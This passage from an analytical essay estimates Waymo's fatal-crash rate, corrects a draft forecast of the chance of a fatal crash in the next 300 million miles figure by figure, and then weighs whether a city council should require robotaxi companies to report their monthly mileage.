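| No fatal crashes in 200 million miles | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two fatal crashes in 360 million miles | 0.56 | 1.75 |

A fleet would need to drive about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below the human rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles. Waymo has had two fatal crashes in 360 million miles, so its best estimate is well below the human rate, but the upper bound is still above it. Fatal crashes are too rare to show on their own whether Waymo is safer than human drivers, though there is strong evidence that it has fewer injury crashes.

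However, the draft's 95% reduction is probably too high for fatal crashes, at least when the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. If it were correct, Waymo would have expected 0.27 fatal crashes over the record's 360 million miles, and the chance of two or more would have been only 3%.

If none of Waymo's fatal crashes so far was its fault, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes it causes is 0.83 per 100 million miles. The chance that it causes at least one over the coming year's 300 million miles could then be anywhere from close to zero to 92%, so a forecaster asked about fault would have to rely much more on judgement.

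### The draft's answer and the checked one

Waymo's own record gives a simple estimate for the question about involvement. Two fatal crashes in 360 million miles imply an expected 1.67 in the next 300 million, and an 81% chance of at least one. The table starts from the draft and corrects one figure at a time, keeping the earlier corrections.

| Correction | Effect on expected crashes | Expected fatal crashes | Chance of at least one |
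|---|---|---|---|
| None (the draft) | | 0.53 | 41% |
| Miles so far: 360 million, not 127 million | × 2.8 | 1.51 | 78% |
| Growth in the total next year: 83%, not 40% | × 2.1 | 3.15 | 96% |
| Human fatal-crash rate: 1.5 per 100 million miles, not 21 | ÷ 14 | 0.23 | 20% |
| Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate: 37%, not 5% | × 7.4 | 1.67 | 81% |

The human rate was the furthest off, by a factor of 14, and correcting it changed the probability the most, from 96% to 20%. The next-largest change, from 20% to 81%, came from replacing the 95%, the draft's only correct figure. An analyst who had corrected the three faulty figures and kept the 95% would have forecast 20%, which is further from the checked answer than the draft was. If 81% is right, the 20% forecast would add 0.37 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.16 for the draft. An analyst who had only updated the mileage would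 have reached 78%, but only because the remaining errors happened to cancel out.

But the human rate makes no difference to the final forecast. The 37% in the last row is Waymo's rate of 0.56 divided by the human rate of 1.5, so multiplying it by the human rate gives 0.56 again. If the human rate were 1.2 or 2.0, the forecast would still be 81%. Time spent choosing between NHTSA's death rate and the National Safety Council's would therefore not have improved this forecast, though the choice could matter for judging whether Waymo is safer than human drivers.

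The figures that matter are the number of fatal crashes so far and the ratio of next year's miles to the miles already driven.

| Change in the assumptions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 million miles next year | 67% |
| 450 million miles next year | 92% |
| Three fatal crashes so far | 92% |
| Fatal-crash rate at the low end of its 90% range | 26% |
| Fatal-crash rate at the high end of its 90% range | Over 99% |

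The third row is a real possibility, because news reports may have missed a crash and someone injured in Phoenix may die. The count is the easiest figure to check, since NHTSA publishes the companies' crash reports, which include the most severe injury alleged in each crash. The mileage total leaves out some driving in newer cities, such as Dallas, so the estimated rate is slightly too high.

The last two rows show how uncertain a rate based on two crashes is. Averaging over the plausible rates with a standard Bayesian method (a Jeffreys prior) gives 78% instead of 81%. A forecast of about 80% is reasonable, and adding a decimal place would not make it more informative.

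### Should a city require mileage reports?

Now suppose a city council is considering whether to make robotaxi companies report how many driverless miles they drive in the city each month. The council has the same data as the forecaster but needs different figures.

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The IIHS researchers counted ten crashes of Zoox robotaxis that people would probably have reported to the police, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from that count. If Zoox had driven 1 million miles, its rate would be 10 per million, more than twice the human rate of 4.06. If it had driven 10 million, its rate would be 1 per million, about a quarter of the human rate.

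The chance of a fatal crash somewhere in the country hardly affects this decision. Whether it is 41% or 81%, the council can't tell how often each company's cars crash on local streets. It can't tell from Waymo's national total either, because results differ between cities. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

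The human crash rate made no difference to the forecast, but the council needs it here as a baseline for comparing the companies. Because human crashes are underreported, comparing every scrape that a robotaxi company reports with the human crashes that reach the police would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. The council would also need to allow for a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. OMB.report describes the new threshold for many of them as expected damage of more than $1,000. Reported crashes may therefore fall after that date without any improvement in safety.

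Local mileage would be useful soon. By the same upper-bound formula, a company needs only about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to show that its rate is below 4.06 per million miles. Twenty cars driven as much as Waymo's would cover that distance in under nine months, but they would take almost 200 years to drive the 200 million miles needed for fatal crashes.

The cost of reporting mileage is probably small. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* cites the agency's estimate that a crash report takes about two hours of work at $126.29 an hour. If a monthly mileage report took as long, it would cost each company about $3,000 a year. Reasonable objections include NHTSA's preference for consistent federal rules over differing state ones. The council would also have to check whether state law allows it to set such a requirement.

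The $3,000 is a rough guess, but it isn't worth much effort to refine, because even ten times that amount would be a minor expense for a company with thousands of cars. It might be a significant expense for a start-up with five cars, so the council could exempt very small fleets or let them report once a year.
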